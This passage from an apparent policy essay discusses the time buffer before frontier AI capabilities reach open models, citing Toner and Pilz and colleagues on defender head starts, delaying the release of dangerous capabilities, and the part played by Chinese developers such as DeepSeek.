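Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short to prevent serious damage, or the necessary changes too hard to make. Somebody might also find a technique that makes models already in wide use much better at hacking, which would give defenders no warning. If several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, she does not like "our chances".

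One reply is that defenders don't have to finish before the buffer ends, because when attackers get a model as good as Mythos Preview, the leading developers will have a better one that defenders can search with. Pilz and colleagues expect this to help in computer security, where the better model can find a flaw before the weaker one does. They doubt it would help much in biology, since even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Toner accepts the idea for some cases, as one part of using the buffer. The approach also requires someone to keep paying for the search and installing the fixes.

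Governments could instead try to delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues think governments should prepare ways to delay capabilities that strongly favor attackers, and Toner supports limited delays but opposes permanent controls. If open models lagged by another six months, the buffer would grow to about 300 to 390 days. In the best case, that would be enough time to develop a vaccine as fast as the first one against COVID-19, but it would be far too short for a law like the AI Act.

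Delaying a model's release to give defenders a head start works only if the developers closest behind the leaders agree to delay too. Those developers include Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek, all Chinese companies. American companies and regulators can decide which defenders get early access to American models, but these three companies largely decide when the head start ends.
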